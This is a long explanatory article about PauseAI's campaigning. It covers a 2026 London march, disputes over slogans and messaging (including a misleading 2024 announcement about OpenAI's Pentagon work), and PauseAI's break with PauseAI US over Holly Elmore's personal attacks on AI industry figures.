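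An attendee who supports PauseAI and was considering a donation disputed this in a reply under the appeal, saying that participants had not converged on anything. The attendee did not think anyone had changed their mind. People at most tables had only listed their concerns. Extinction appeared on several lists, including the final one, because people who already believed in it had mentioned it at their tables. The organising groups had agreed on the pause before the march began. The attendee wondered whether da Rui and Fournes had misunderstood the order of events.

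The marcher who counted three people worried about extinction at one table gave a similar account several months earlier, before the claim was made. The summary of that table's conversation and the final summary for the whole room each put extinction first in a long list. Another table reported that the only thing all its members could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp, a far smaller demand than an international treaty.

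Neither witness heard every conversation, and the second admits they mostly stopped listening after the WhatsApp table. Some people who came because of their jobs may well have come to favour a pause more while they ate. But da Rui and Fournes made a claim about the attendees in general and gave no vote, count or written conclusion to support it. Real Media reported only that dozens of people had developed a strategy that Pull the Plug would promote in the following months. PauseAI's claim is probably wrong, or at best greatly exaggerates something that happened at one or two tables.

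The word "assembly" may also give the discussion more authority than it deserves. PauseAI's press release accurately called it a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", but the funding appeal called it a "citizens' assembly". The people in the church had selected themselves by joining a protest about AI, rather than being drawn by lot. One attendee thought this defeated the purpose of an assembly, which is to represent the population. Another pointed out that such discussions have other uses, since people remember more of what they have talked through and are more likely to come back if they have made friends. On that view the assembly may have been worth holding, even though its conclusions aren't evidence of what the British public thinks.

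### Too little extinction, or too much

The marcher who described the WhatsApp table had never been to a protest before. The marcher was close to PauseAI's image of its members, a technology enthusiast who thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone but otherwise expected AI to be good for humanity. The marcher thought a treaty would damage the economy and disliked the government oversight it would need, but considered extinction much worse. The marcher was a friend of da Rui and showed her the account before publishing it.

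Even so, the marcher's account was mostly negative. One speaker attacked monopolies, although no single company controls frontier AI. Another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, which the marcher saw nothing wrong with. Someone said Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, at a time when the American government was punishing the company for refusing. The marcher liked Fournes's speech and heard a few references to extinction, but felt that generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed them. A few home-made placards simply insulted AI.

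The marcher suspected that Pull the Plug and its partners had chosen most of the speakers, and argued that speakers set the tone of a march more than any individual in the crowd does. This is the most useful part of the complaint because the organisers could act on it. Miller had negotiated separate brands and separate demands, but people in the street hear whoever is speaking. Even if half the crowd came for PauseAI, a programme with most of its speeches on other subjects would represent that half poorly. PauseAI could have asked for an equal number of speakers, or for every speaker to mention the agreed demand. It also had some responsibility for its own share of the programme, since another attendee complained that a PauseAI representative had not mentioned extinction.

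A full-time PauseAI volunteer accepted the description as about right but disagreed about its importance. The volunteer argued that the march was for the general public, journalists and the politicians who listen to them, not for readers of a forum about AI risk, and wrote that turnout had risen and the "dilution cost was low". In the volunteer's view, people who fear that AI will take away their influence over their own lives can naturally come to worry about extinction, and technical people need to learn a good deal from experienced campaigners.

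The volunteer is right about the audience. The marcher already supported a pause, so the marcher's disappointment with the day did little harm to PauseAI's efforts to persuade the public. But "low" is only the volunteer's assertion. The marcher would consider coming to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group the marcher disliked. If many supporters felt that way, PauseAI would be losing committed members to gain people who came for one afternoon. There is no sign that many did. Another attendee had expected to feel conflicted but came away pleased, and trusted Miller and da Rui more than before.

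The blogger sayyesdono, on the other side of the argument, had almost the reverse experience. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono reports hearing too much "doomer" talk about superintelligence and too much praise for how wonderful AI might be if somebody moderated it. Sayyesdono considers AI a marketing term for many different technologies, often badly used, and thought the fear of extinction was detached from the places where people encounter those technologies. Sayyesdono also thought it futile to ask companies to show their morality by accepting regulation, because the economic system made them what they are, and a bit daft to march past closed offices on a Saturday.

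One person left the march thinking that extinction had received too little attention, and another that it had dominated. Both may have remembered most clearly the speeches that annoyed them. Their accounts suggest that the programme was mixed and that this irritated people with firm views on either side. But sayyesdono saw potential in how the march had brought different strands together, and did not think the speakers necessarily represented the crowd.

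### What reached the public

If the march was meant for outsiders, press coverage is a better measure of its success than the marchers' feelings. The disappointed marcher accepted this, and wrote that the day would seem more worthwhile if journalists presented it as a protest about extinction rather than billionaires. The first reports the marcher saw were a surprisingly favourable one from SW Londoner, a local news site, and a mixed one from *MIT Technology Review*.

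PauseAI may have benefited more from pictures than from articles. According to da Rui and Fournes, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and several other papers illustrated articles about public concern over AI with images of placards demanding a pause. This is a real but modest success for Miller's policy of separate branding. People can read PauseAI's demand on a placard whatever the speakers are talking about, but a reader who glances at the word "pause" learns only what some protesters want, not that they fear extinction or want a treaty. Newspapers also use stock pictures of protests without reporting on the protest itself, so a list of such papers makes the coverage sound fuller than it was.

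The American attack on Iran began on the same day as the march. The PauseAI volunteer thought that the attack and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had reduced the attention the march received.

Journalists who wrote about the march at length disagreed about its purpose. Real Media described a new movement, Pull the Plug, that had "joined forces" with PauseAI to demand regulation. It said the marchers opposed the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not AI itself, and that a coalition of groups wanted citizens' assemblies. It mentioned that Hassabis supported a pause in principle, but did not report that the march had demanded the same from other chief executives. Its coverage explained Pull the Plug's demand much better than PauseAI's.

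In *The Spectator*, Evans named neither group and did not mention a pause. He described an "anti-robot movement" that blocked a bus, delayed an ambulance and wanted rules but could not explain how to enforce them. When the crowd booed nuclear power, he felt he had met "a tribe of cavemen howling at an eclipse". He wrote that people in the 1970s had expected the silicon chip to abolish most jobs, but that it had created more work than it destroyed. He reported a student's chant that everyone would die if companies built "Big AI", but he treated it as a symptom of the marchers' misery and did not discuss whether it might be true.

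Evans would probably have mocked any protest about AI. But his best evidence that the marchers disliked technology in general was their booing in response to a guest's speech about energy, a subject on which PauseAI has no position. A speech by a machine learning engineer would have made it harder to portray PauseAI's own supporters as cavemen.

Transformer, which covers AI policy and was much more sympathetic, explained who the two groups were, quoted leaders of both and described PauseAI's demand accurately. It said the groups' different motives were both a challenge and an opportunity, and that the organisers' next test would be holding the coalition together. But it too wrote that the march might lay the foundations for a "mass anti-AI movement", a description that both PauseAI and Pull the Plug reject.

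## Which slogans and messages have PauseAI's members disputed?

PauseAI's members want a pause but often disagree about how to ask for one. The wording matters because most people who encounter the movement only see a placard or hear a few seconds of chanting. Some supporters have objected to insulting chants, and some to an announcement that misled people about OpenAI. Others have complained that PauseAI sometimes doesn't mention extinction.

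### "Techbros, back in the basement"

Part of the crowd at the London march in February 2026 chanted "CEOs, back in the basement! Techbros, back in the basement!" "Techbro" is a mocking word for a brash, usually male, technology worker or entrepreneur. One marcher, a technology enthusiast who feared extinction, responded with an obscenity in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* and wrote that organisers who wanted such people at protests should know how the chant made the marcher feel.

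Another marcher wrote that the chant had set off a long debate in PauseAI UK's group chat about whether the word "techbro" helped or hurt the cause. This marcher thought the word's opponents had eventually won, but that is one person's impression, and it is unclear whether anyone made a rule against the word for later protests.

According to Evans's hostile column in *The Spectator*, the host of the opening rally also used the word, asking whether people could trust "the tech bros" with their data, so anyone who wanted to drop it would have had to speak to the host as well as the marchers.

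PauseAI has practical reasons to drop the chant. At the same march, Fournes encouraged people inside AI companies to become whistleblowers, and they are less likely to take that risk for a crowd that jeers at their profession. The basement alludes to an old joke about awkward programmers who never left their parents' house, and that description fits many of PauseAI's early supporters about as well as it fits Sam Altman. The chant also includes no demand for the companies to meet.

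Some people thought chants like this were unavoidable. One commenter argued that protest is a left-wing medium and that the people who are good at it do not think like people who worry about superintelligence. Someone else suggested "populist" was more accurate than "left-wing". In a separate discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant said that people who will only attend protests where everyone is reasonable, well informed and in agreement with them are choosing small protests. That is a good argument for tolerating an ally's placard, but a weaker one for keeping "techbro", because a host can stop using a word without turning anyone away.

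### What a passer-by would learn

Other slogans associated with the march were less insulting but gave very different impressions of the cause. "Stop the slop" refers to the low-quality text and pictures that people produce with AI. Passers-by would understand it at once and might well agree, but PauseAI's treaty would not stop people from producing this material, because it would leave today's image generators and chatbots in use. The slogan also suggests that AI does poor work, which conflicts with PauseAI's warning that AI is becoming too capable.

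The group Pull the Plug says on its website that it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI", but its name sounds like a broader demand to switch AI off. Its placards that showed only a sad-looking electrical socket didn't make the narrower aim clear either. In her account for Extinction Rebellion UK, a volunteer insisted that the marchers' placards had not called for "the plug to be pulled on everything new". She probably felt the need to say this because Pull the Plug had co-organised the march.

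"Pause AI, 'cause we don't wanna die" is much closer to PauseAI's case because it contains both the demand and the main reason for it. But a listener would not learn from it that the pause applies only to frontier AI, or why a chatbot might kill anyone. It may also fail to motivate people, since extinction motivated participants least in the Social Change Lab trial.

One marcher tried to move the crowd further in this direction by starting the chant "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI" near the front. It echoes the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that PauseAI helped to promote. The chant caught on a little, and the marcher thought this was the only thing that made attending worthwhile. People who know the book would understand the chant, but a shopper at King's Cross probably wouldn't know what "it" meant.

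Placards can carry more detail than chants. One of PauseAI's read "if you can't steer, don't race", which sums up the problem in six words without mentioning death. On another, PauseAI asked companies not to build artificial general intelligence until experts agreed that it would not cause extinction. This was the most accurate of the messages, but it was far too long to use as a chant.

Some supporters dislike chanting altogether. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* expresses unease about call-and-response chants in which everyone shouts the same prediction, such as that "we" will stop some disaster, but opposes giving them up until somebody invents something better.

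### Calling executives "reckless"

PauseAI's protesters have also named executives in their chants. Around the end of 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused them of "juvenile stunts" and of calling Altman and Dario Amodei evil. Another participant objected that the critic's source did not show this. The critic conceded that they might have misremembered, and quoted chants from a video in which protesters said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis and Amodei were "reckless". The critic still called the charge "directionally correct", and thought such scenes would make it harder to build the relationships needed to pass laws.

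Someone replied that "reckless" was tame by the standards of protest, and contrasted it with a sign accusing an American university of funding genocide. This seems right. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, and PauseAI wrote in its September 2025 newsletter that Hassabis and Amodei had both said AI might kill everybody. Unlike "OpenAI sucks", "reckless" is a specific charge about an executive's conduct, which the executive could dispute by arguing that a careful company does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it.

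Critics also call PauseAI unserious partly because they mistake another group's messages for its own, which can happen however carefully PauseAI chooses its words. In the same discussion, another critic called a press release "abysmal" and said it made PauseAI sound like cranks in tinfoil hats. A reader pointed out that the release seemed to come from Stop AI, a more confrontational group with a similar name.

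People who work on policy worry that PauseAI's inexperience makes more work for them. One compared the group to beginners who join a professional football team, miss their passes and force the professionals to cover for them. A supporter answered that no other group was pushing hard for a pause.

Some studies have examined whether protests backfire, but they mainly compare peaceful protest with violence and don't show whether a chant like "reckless" persuades more people than "Pause AI". A supporter who planned to donate to PauseAI had listed the risk that protests might backfire among the reasons not to. After reviewing the best studies available, the supporter became more confident that peaceful protests work, and judged PauseAI's tactics to be similar to those in the studies.

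Here too, allies can complicate PauseAI's messaging. Mills reported that in December 2026 giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the second March Against the Machines, which PauseAI did not organise.

### The protest over OpenAI and the Pentagon

The most serious dispute about accuracy followed a protest outside OpenAI's offices on 12 February 2024. Holly Elmore had planned it about six weeks earlier as a general protest against the company. In January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and *Time* then reported that the company would work with the Pentagon. Elmore based the protest's "small ask" on this news, a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to cover the protest, and kept a pause as the "big ask".

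The smaller demand was that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. Critics of present-day AI were also worried about OpenAI dropping its ban on military use. In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, linked the change to the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza and said the remaining policy was vague. In principle, then, the demand suited a broad movement.

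In her announcement, Elmore mistakenly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's mission. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, the rules for how customers may use its products. Elmore explained that she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then begun using the word for both documents. She was horrified when she noticed, because breaking a founding promise would have been much worse than changing a usage policy. She spent hours finding places where the error had appeared, added a note to the corrected description and told the protesters' group chat. The protest went ahead with the same demand.

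Mikhail Samin, who had worked on a website calling for a moratorium on AI, attended the protest. He accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake but thought the corrected announcement was still misleading. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024), where "EA" means effective altruist, he pointed out that OpenAI's work for the military consisted of developing open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still forbade customers to develop weapons. Samin added that the old policy had never prevented OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the Pentagon, because it covered only the company's public services.

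The announcement mentioned none of this. It said that OpenAI had deleted its ban on harmful military uses and, in the next sentence, that the Pentagon would become a client. Most readers would conclude that OpenAI had begun helping the army to fight. The day after the protest, Samin spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn about the cybersecurity work, and by his account they agreed that the messaging had misled people. One of his housemates had lost interest in attending after hearing the details. Samin proposed a useful test, which is whether people become more willing to join a protest as they learn more of the facts.

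He had also warned Elmore on 31 January, nearly two weeks before the protest, that people without the background might think OpenAI was helping with military attacks. Elmore later said she had found his criticisms confusing. She had understood him to be arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless, which she did not accept, and she thought an announcement had no room for every detail. The two also disagreed about what they had said to each other in private.

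Elmore initially defended the demand itself, arguing that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for more military work, so someone who feared AI weapons had good reason to object early. In other statements she had said that the policy still banned weapons. But during the discussion she conceded that she had been too familiar with the subject to see how a newcomer would read the text, and that with a clearer head she would have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy. She blamed haste and logistics, and planned to have her first employee check all future communications.

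Other readers mostly agreed with Samin about the text and with Elmore about her motives. One called the announcement significantly misleading and said that a newcomer who found out would probably stop listening to the organisation. This reader also thought misleading claims hurt campaigners more than companies, because people who decide that both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which benefits whoever already has power. The reader offered no opinion on whether Elmore had meant to deceive anyone, and suggested that Samin replace "deceptive" with "misleading". Another reader thought people were making too much of a minor issue.

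Samin at first left out Elmore's name and blamed the effective altruism community for lacking a way to catch such errors. He added her name after she replied publicly. Elmore rejected his proposal for community-wide safeguards, saying that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need that community's approval.

A supporter who had attended an earlier PauseAI protest stayed away from this one because he did not think OpenAI's military work had much to do with extinction. He also felt that his presence at future protests might count as support for "some other random controversy". His objection matters more to a group that wants members with differing views. Elmore had written that most onlookers would only ever know the message as "Pause AI". Yet Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024), published the day after the protest, led its headline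 with the military story. It also repeated the organisers' line about boundaries that OpenAI had "revised out of convenience", the kind of accusation Elmore later wished she had cut.

The demand also attracted people. Samin counted three or four pro-Palestinian activists who came because they thought OpenAI might be helping Israel. A commenter on the London march later recalled that the best speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI had condemned AI companies' part in violence against Palestinians, and had spoken with more passion than anyone else there. The commenter dated this to March 2024 but was probably remembering the February protest.

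Elmore's prediction has proved more accurate than her announcement. Transformer reported that by the week of the London march, OpenAI had become the Pentagon's supplier of AI for classified systems. Protesters in 2024 had good reason to worry about where OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon was heading, but they still deserved to know what OpenAI was doing at the time.

### Removing the word "temporary"

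In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement. It explained that the word had seemed to imply that the pause would be short, and said that its position had not changed.

More than 700 people had signed the old version. PauseAI told them in a newsletter that they could email to have their names removed, and kept the rest on the list. That seems reasonable for a clarification, although a signatory who missed the newsletter would not have known to email. For someone who had signed only because the pause was supposed to be temporary, the change was substantive.

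Without the word "temporary", the new statement is more honest about how long a pause might last, but probably harder to win support for. The word reassured people who like technology and feared a permanent ban. "Pause" still implies that development will resume, but the statement is no longer explicit about this.

### Leaving out extinction

On its values page, PauseAI promises not to "sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable". In mid-2026, a supporter who was considering a donation doubted that it was keeping this promise. In a comment on the funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, the supporter wrote that a PauseAI representative had given a speech at the London march without mentioning existential risk. The supporter did not object to speakers from other groups talking about other harms, which was to be expected at a joint march.

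The supporter had noticed the same omission in campaigns to contact British MPs and suspected that it was tactical, which the supporter thought would be a mistake. The supporter acknowledged that PauseAI's official positions and talking points mention an existential threat, and asked whether its public communication mentioned it anywhere.

PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk at the march, according to Transformer's reporter. Irina Tavera's speech about autonomous weapons may have been the one that disappointed the supporter. Both accounts could be true if some leaders mentioned extinction and one did not. In the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, said that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die".

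The complaint about letters to MPs is harder to check because the supporter quoted none. PauseAI has an obvious reason to leave extinction out of them, though, because a politician can support a modest request without believing that AI might kill everyone. In 2025, 60 politicians signed an open letter in which PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. According to da Rui and Fournes, the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. It gave the institute early access to its next major model a couple of months after the letter, though that doesn't prove the letter was the cause.

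Another argument for restraint came from a participant in the forum discussion of PauseAI, who said that few useful policies besides pausing address extinction, so it was better to talk to politicians about less extreme catastrophes. This is sensible advice for a group that wants new safety tests, but less so for PauseAI, which wants a pause.

PauseAI's German chapter has been more direct. It briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag on existential risk, and 152 professors signed its statement in favour of "red lines" for AI. These results and ControlAI's success among British parliamentarians suggest that politicians will listen to a frank warning, but they don't show how many would support a treaty.

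### Starting with jobs

PauseAI's main campaign of mid-2026 shows one way to begin with everyday worries without hiding the risk of human extinction. *AI is not just coming for your job* opens with the claim that AI companies are racing to automate every job, including the reader's. It moves on to systems that decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail. It only then describes machines that are more capable than people in every field and that their makers do not know how to control, and warns of human extinction.

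A reader who stops after the first part will learn only about work. But the title indicates that more follows, and the warning is on the same page as the invitation to join. This changes the order of presentation but doesn't sugarcoat the message. A speech or letter that never mentions extinction is much less consistent with the promise on the values page.

The campaign's opening does exaggerate. The evidence PauseAI cites is OpenAI's aim to build systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which is alarming but doesn't cover every job on the planet. PauseAI quotes OpenAI correctly here, but the announcement of the 2024 protest, as Samin reproduced it, had "all" instead of "most".

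The campaign also words the demand differently from the 2025 statement. It asks for a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. It drops democratic control as a condition for ending the pause, although it says it wants to keep humans in charge, and it asks for "international coordination" instead of a treaty. A worker who joins through this page could reasonably think that a good enough safety test would end the pause, even if the system then took her job.

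PauseAI used the campaign to look for allies among unions, students, parents, healthcare workers and artists, and asked them for stories about how AI was changing their lives. Its French chapter recruited six partner organisations, collected more than seventy testimonies and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. Da Rui and Fournes also estimate that people sent over 1,000 emails to decision-makers. These figures show that the subject can mobilise people in France, but they don't measure how many of them came to worry about extinction.

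One of the forum critics went further, arguing that few people would march about a danger they could not feel, and that PauseAI should either put extinction "on the backburner" and attack AI more broadly, over plagiarism and lost jobs, or give up protesting. The critic put turnout at the time at about a dozen. PauseAI has since drawn much larger crowds while keeping extinction in its message, so the choice was less stark than the critic thought.

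In September 2026, PauseAI UK could lead with extinction because the news was already covering it widely. An Anthropic researcher had warned of a more than 10% chance of human extinction, and IBTimes UK used that figure in the headline of its report on a protest outside Downing Street, *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). According to Foot, tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Joseph Miller told him, "If we don't pause, 10 per cent is somewhat optimistic." He added that he did not expect extinction, because he thought people would recognise the danger and stop.

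This result was striking because the message had come last in the Social Change Lab trial. But the warning came from inside an AI company and coincided with stories about AI agents hacking businesses. The same words on a placard might have achieved little a month earlier. Even this simple message changed as it spread. IBTimes UK reported a 10% chance within a decade, while Foot wrote by the end of the decade, which would leave about four years.

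## Why did PauseAI break with PauseAI US?

Around September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The leadership in question was mainly Holly Elmore, who had publicly condemned employees of AI companies by name, as well as safety researchers she thought too friendly with them. Fournes wrote that attacks on people's character were incompatible with nonviolence. Elmore thinks polite disagreement lets such people carry on as before. Both organisations still wanted an international treaty to pause frontier AI.

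### Two organisations with one name

Elmore was already running PauseAI's American side when she gave an early interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She had noticed that journalists cared more about a conflict with Meta than about what governments should do, because a complaint is easier to understand when the opponents are clear. This was partly why she planned her next protest at OpenAI. She also thought the line between activists and insiders was oddly blurred in AI, and asked listeners to imagine the same blurring between climate campaigners and oil executives.

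PauseAI's website described a network in which national organisations such as PauseAI US ran their own campaigns while PauseAI coordinated them globally. This became awkward in mid-2026, when da Rui and Fournes appealed for money in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, which covered PauseAI US in a one-sentence note calling it a distinct entity. One reader replied that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what PauseAI US had done, and asked for more candour from people seeking funds. A PauseAI employee answered that this history was not central to the appeal, but promised that the group would say more about it. Another reader thought the note misunderstood public perception, since anything one group did would reflect on the other.

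Press coverage gave that reader some support. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had used the international group's Discord server, but Goldman's article about this carried a photograph of Elmore on Capitol Hill. Although the caption named her organisation correctly, someone who saw only the headline and the picture would have connected her with a server she did not run.

The confusion also harmed the international group. After the break, one person wrote that they had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group had done. Another had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach.

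### What Fournes objected to

Fournes told supporters they could point out harmful actions but should not attack the character of the people responsible. "We do not make humans the problem," he wrote. He thought nobody would win a pause by vilifying people they were "trying to bring to the table". He also believed the AI safety community was beginning to support a pause, and wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

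PauseAI had held this view before the quarrel became public. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* already ruled out verbal aggression and derogatory remarks. After the attacks on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI wrote that it rejected personal attacks because they were unethical, not because they were ineffective. Other nonviolent movements have made a similar distinction. Martin Luther King, for example, taught protesters to oppose injustice rather than the people who committed it.

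The phrase about the table puzzled some readers because they saw no reason for a movement against AI companies to negotiate with them. One guessed that Fournes did not mean people like Altman. But in its April statement, PauseAI had listed industry among the groups it wanted at the table, along with citizens, civil society and politicians. PauseAI has also asked chief executives to support a pause in principle, and they are less likely to agree if the people asking have just called them evil.

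### Elmore's case for confrontation

Elmore's argument starts from her estimate that the chance of disaster is 50 to 60%, which she gave Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. If she is even roughly right, people who build more capable models are endangering everyone. She compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes and asked why anyone would refuse to stop it first, since people could restart it later.

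Elmore does not make an exception for safety researchers. She argues that most of them now work for the AI companies or depend on them for access to their models, so they cannot provide independent scrutiny. She also argues that solving alignment would not be enough, because a machine powerful enough to do people a lot of good could also do them a lot of harm, and she thinks only proper government can determine which it does. She told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. When Joe Carlsmith, formerly of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she publicly accused him of selling out, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

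Elmore thinks such people stay because of money, friendship and status. Some own shares in the companies, and colleagues help one another justify staying. She had spent ten years as an organiser in effective altruism, and early on she asked why nobody was warning the public about AI. People told her the subject sounded too weird and that they should fix the problem themselves. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she wrote that she had given up trying to persuade effective altruists and would concentrate on the wider public. She has also accused them of using demands for rigour and politeness to avoid asking whether they should support a pause.

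According to one critic's summary, Elmore gives four reasons for angry confrontation: the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry exchange can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public criticism brings in donations and recruits.

Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, added an argument about norms. People generally think of AI researchers as the elite of technology and academia. He reasoned that if those researchers are putting everyone at risk, their reputation should reflect it, but that most people will not voice a harsh judgement until someone else has. Elmore goes further than he would, and he finds that this gives him more room to speak. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry* similarly argues that safety advocates hold back because they see company staff as members of their own tribe,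 and often as friends or housemates.

Elmore and Shapira are right that friendliness can be misleading. If an engineer's friends say his work may kill everyone but never show disapproval, he could reasonably conclude that they don't mean it.

It is much harder to judge why a particular person took a job. One researcher may join Anthropic for the salary, and another because he believes he can make its models safer. Elmore can argue that both chose wrongly without knowing their motives, but she cannot fairly call both sell-outs. Shapira also told her that she sometimes condemned people on a subjective impression, without giving enough reasoning for a neutral reader to reach the same conclusion.

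### Can people condemn an action without judging the person?

Several critics of Fournes's email disliked Elmore's conduct but thought his distinction made no sense, because a person's actions are some of the best evidence of their character. One wrote that people need to judge each other's character in order to cooperate ethically, and that it was absurd to treat such judgements as a kind of violence. PauseAI can hardly avoid making them itself, since it wants a binding treaty partly because it does not trust companies to keep voluntary promises.

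One reader defended the distinction by comparing it to marriage counselling, where couples can often work through complaints about behaviour but rarely recover once one spouse decides the other has a bad character. Another suspected that "character" was a tactful way of referring to a long pattern of conduct that Fournes could not have described in detail without seeming petty.

One commenter suggested separate rules for organisations and individuals. PauseAI could point out that OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to dismiss the chief executive, and that Altman stayed in charge after it tried. Members could decide for themselves whether to trust him. This would suit an organisation whose members agree only on wanting a pause, because PauseAI cannot judge a person on behalf of all its members, although it can check facts. It would not have satisfied Elmore, because according to another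 commenter she regarded her criticism of individuals as representative of PauseAI US.

PauseAI's own leaders sometimes come close to personal attacks. Fournes told the London marchers that leaving the industry was the only decent thing to do, which implicitly criticizes those who stay. In their appeal, da Rui and Fournes described some corporate and government actors as "reckless" and prepared to gamble with everyone's lives. But they did not name anyone in that passage, whereas Elmore names individuals, including people whose job is to reduce the danger.

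Naming people also makes mistakes more harmful. One safety advocate complained that Elmore had condemned him over a post about AI companies that he had meant as a joke. Another reader also took the post seriously and did not blame Elmore for doing the same. If she had criticised only the post, he could have settled the matter by explaining the joke.

### Trials for AI developers

Elmore has also publicly argued for something like the Nuremberg trials, at which the Allies prosecuted Nazi leaders after the Second World War. She imagined an AI disaster bad enough to convince the public of the danger but small enough for humanity to survive, after which people would want to hold those responsible to account. She pointed out that defendants at Nuremberg had also argued that no law forbade what they did.

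One commenter thought this went beyond criticism and amounted to an indirect call for state violence. Others strongly disagreed, arguing that courts exist so that people do not have to take revenge themselves. One of them said that laws against reckless endangerment might already cover some AI development, and that everyone should accept the result if courts decided otherwise.

But Nuremberg is an unfortunate model for that argument. As another reader pointed out, the tribunal executed Julius Streicher, a newspaper publisher, after convicting him only of crimes against humanity, an offence that the Allies had defined for the trials. People who work on AI, or merely promote it, could easily take the comparison as a threat of retroactive punishment. The defender of trials made a much clearer proposal when he said he would personally ask for prosecutions under existing law and for new laws against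 dangerous AI development.

A call for a fair trial may be bad strategy even though it is not violence. One reader argued that opponents fight harder when they cannot retreat. An engineer who fears prosecution for past work has less reason to resign and blow the whistle, because describing the company's work publicly could also mean confessing. Another commenter noted that safety researchers inside companies can write papers that PauseAI could show to politicians, and these researchers would probably be less willing to help people who planned to put them on trial.

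### Does confrontation win supporters?

There is little evidence that confrontation brings in supporters. One reader said they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of some of Elmore's past posts. But the posts this donor named were earlier ones that, judging by their titles, argued for public advocacy and a pause. Someone else thought her antagonistic tone attracted people disillusioned with effective altruism who still cared about its causes, which is plausible but only an impression.

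An Effective Altruism Forum user looked at the votes on Elmore's posts and comments. Two frustrated comments about the movement's closeness to AI companies had scores of 51 and 39. A post telling readers they were selling out and needed to wake up had a score of only 3 from 60 votes, so it must have drawn many votes both for and against. These figures suggest that many readers accepted the criticism but disliked being accused, although votes do not show whether anyone changed their mind or left a job.

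Supporters of confrontation also cited the radical flank effect, in which a militant group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. One commenter said that scholars of social movements broadly agree that this happens, but did not think highly of their research. Another doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked well for animal advocates, whose movement Elmore knows from experience. A third recalled that physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons later helped win arms agreements. The AI safety field is also small enough that a few people changing their minds could matter, which favours Fournes's approach.

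Even if the radical flank effect is real, it is a reason for the two groups to separate. A moderate group benefits from the contrast with a militant one only if people can tell them apart, and that was difficult while both organisations were called PauseAI.

### Did fear of losing funders shape the statement?

One commenter blamed funders for the reasoning in Fournes's email. The commenter said the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety groups, had refused to support advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character recommended it. The commenter thought PauseAI had become so afraid of upsetting funders and their allies, some of whom were angry with PauseAI US, that it had started to treat criticism as a breach of nonviolence.

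PauseAI had reason to worry about money. Even after a new donation, Fournes expected its funds to last only about two months beyond October. He also wrote that a good reputation was very important to PauseAI, and that people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately kept some distance from its advocacy. That November, Gates (2026) warned in a survey of grassroots groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, that a shortage of money can make organisations too cautious to act.

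But PauseAI had called personal attacks unethical months before the break, so money is more likely to explain when it broke with PauseAI US than why it objected to such attacks. Not every funder avoided Elmore, either. The Future of Life Institute's $200,000 grant equaled about 45% of the $440,000 she had budgeted for the year. Another reader thought it wasn't petty for PauseAI to want to end its association with PauseAI US if that association was costing it money.

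### Who the quarrel was about

Elmore welcomed artists, unions and others who join because of present-day harms as warmly as PauseAI did, so the two organisations did not split over them. One commenter still feared that pressing everyone to take a side on extinction, as she did, would drive away people worried about surveillance or lost jobs.

PauseAI and PauseAI US disagreed about people who understand the argument about extinction but still work for AI companies, or stay on good terms with those who do. PauseAI only asks members to want a pause, so an Anthropic researcher who wants one could presumably join without resigning. Elmore would probably expect that researcher to leave Anthropic first. She has told effective altruists that those who come to agree with her will be welcome, but that the movement does not need them until then.

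The break also showed that PauseAI's limits on methods go beyond its ban on law-breaking. It disowned Elmore over lawful conduct that many of its critics did not consider violent. One of them disliked the idea of pushing out peaceful campaigners for being harsh, and predicted that Elmore would sound level-headed to most Americans after mass unemployment or an AI disaster on the scale of the Bhopal gas leak.

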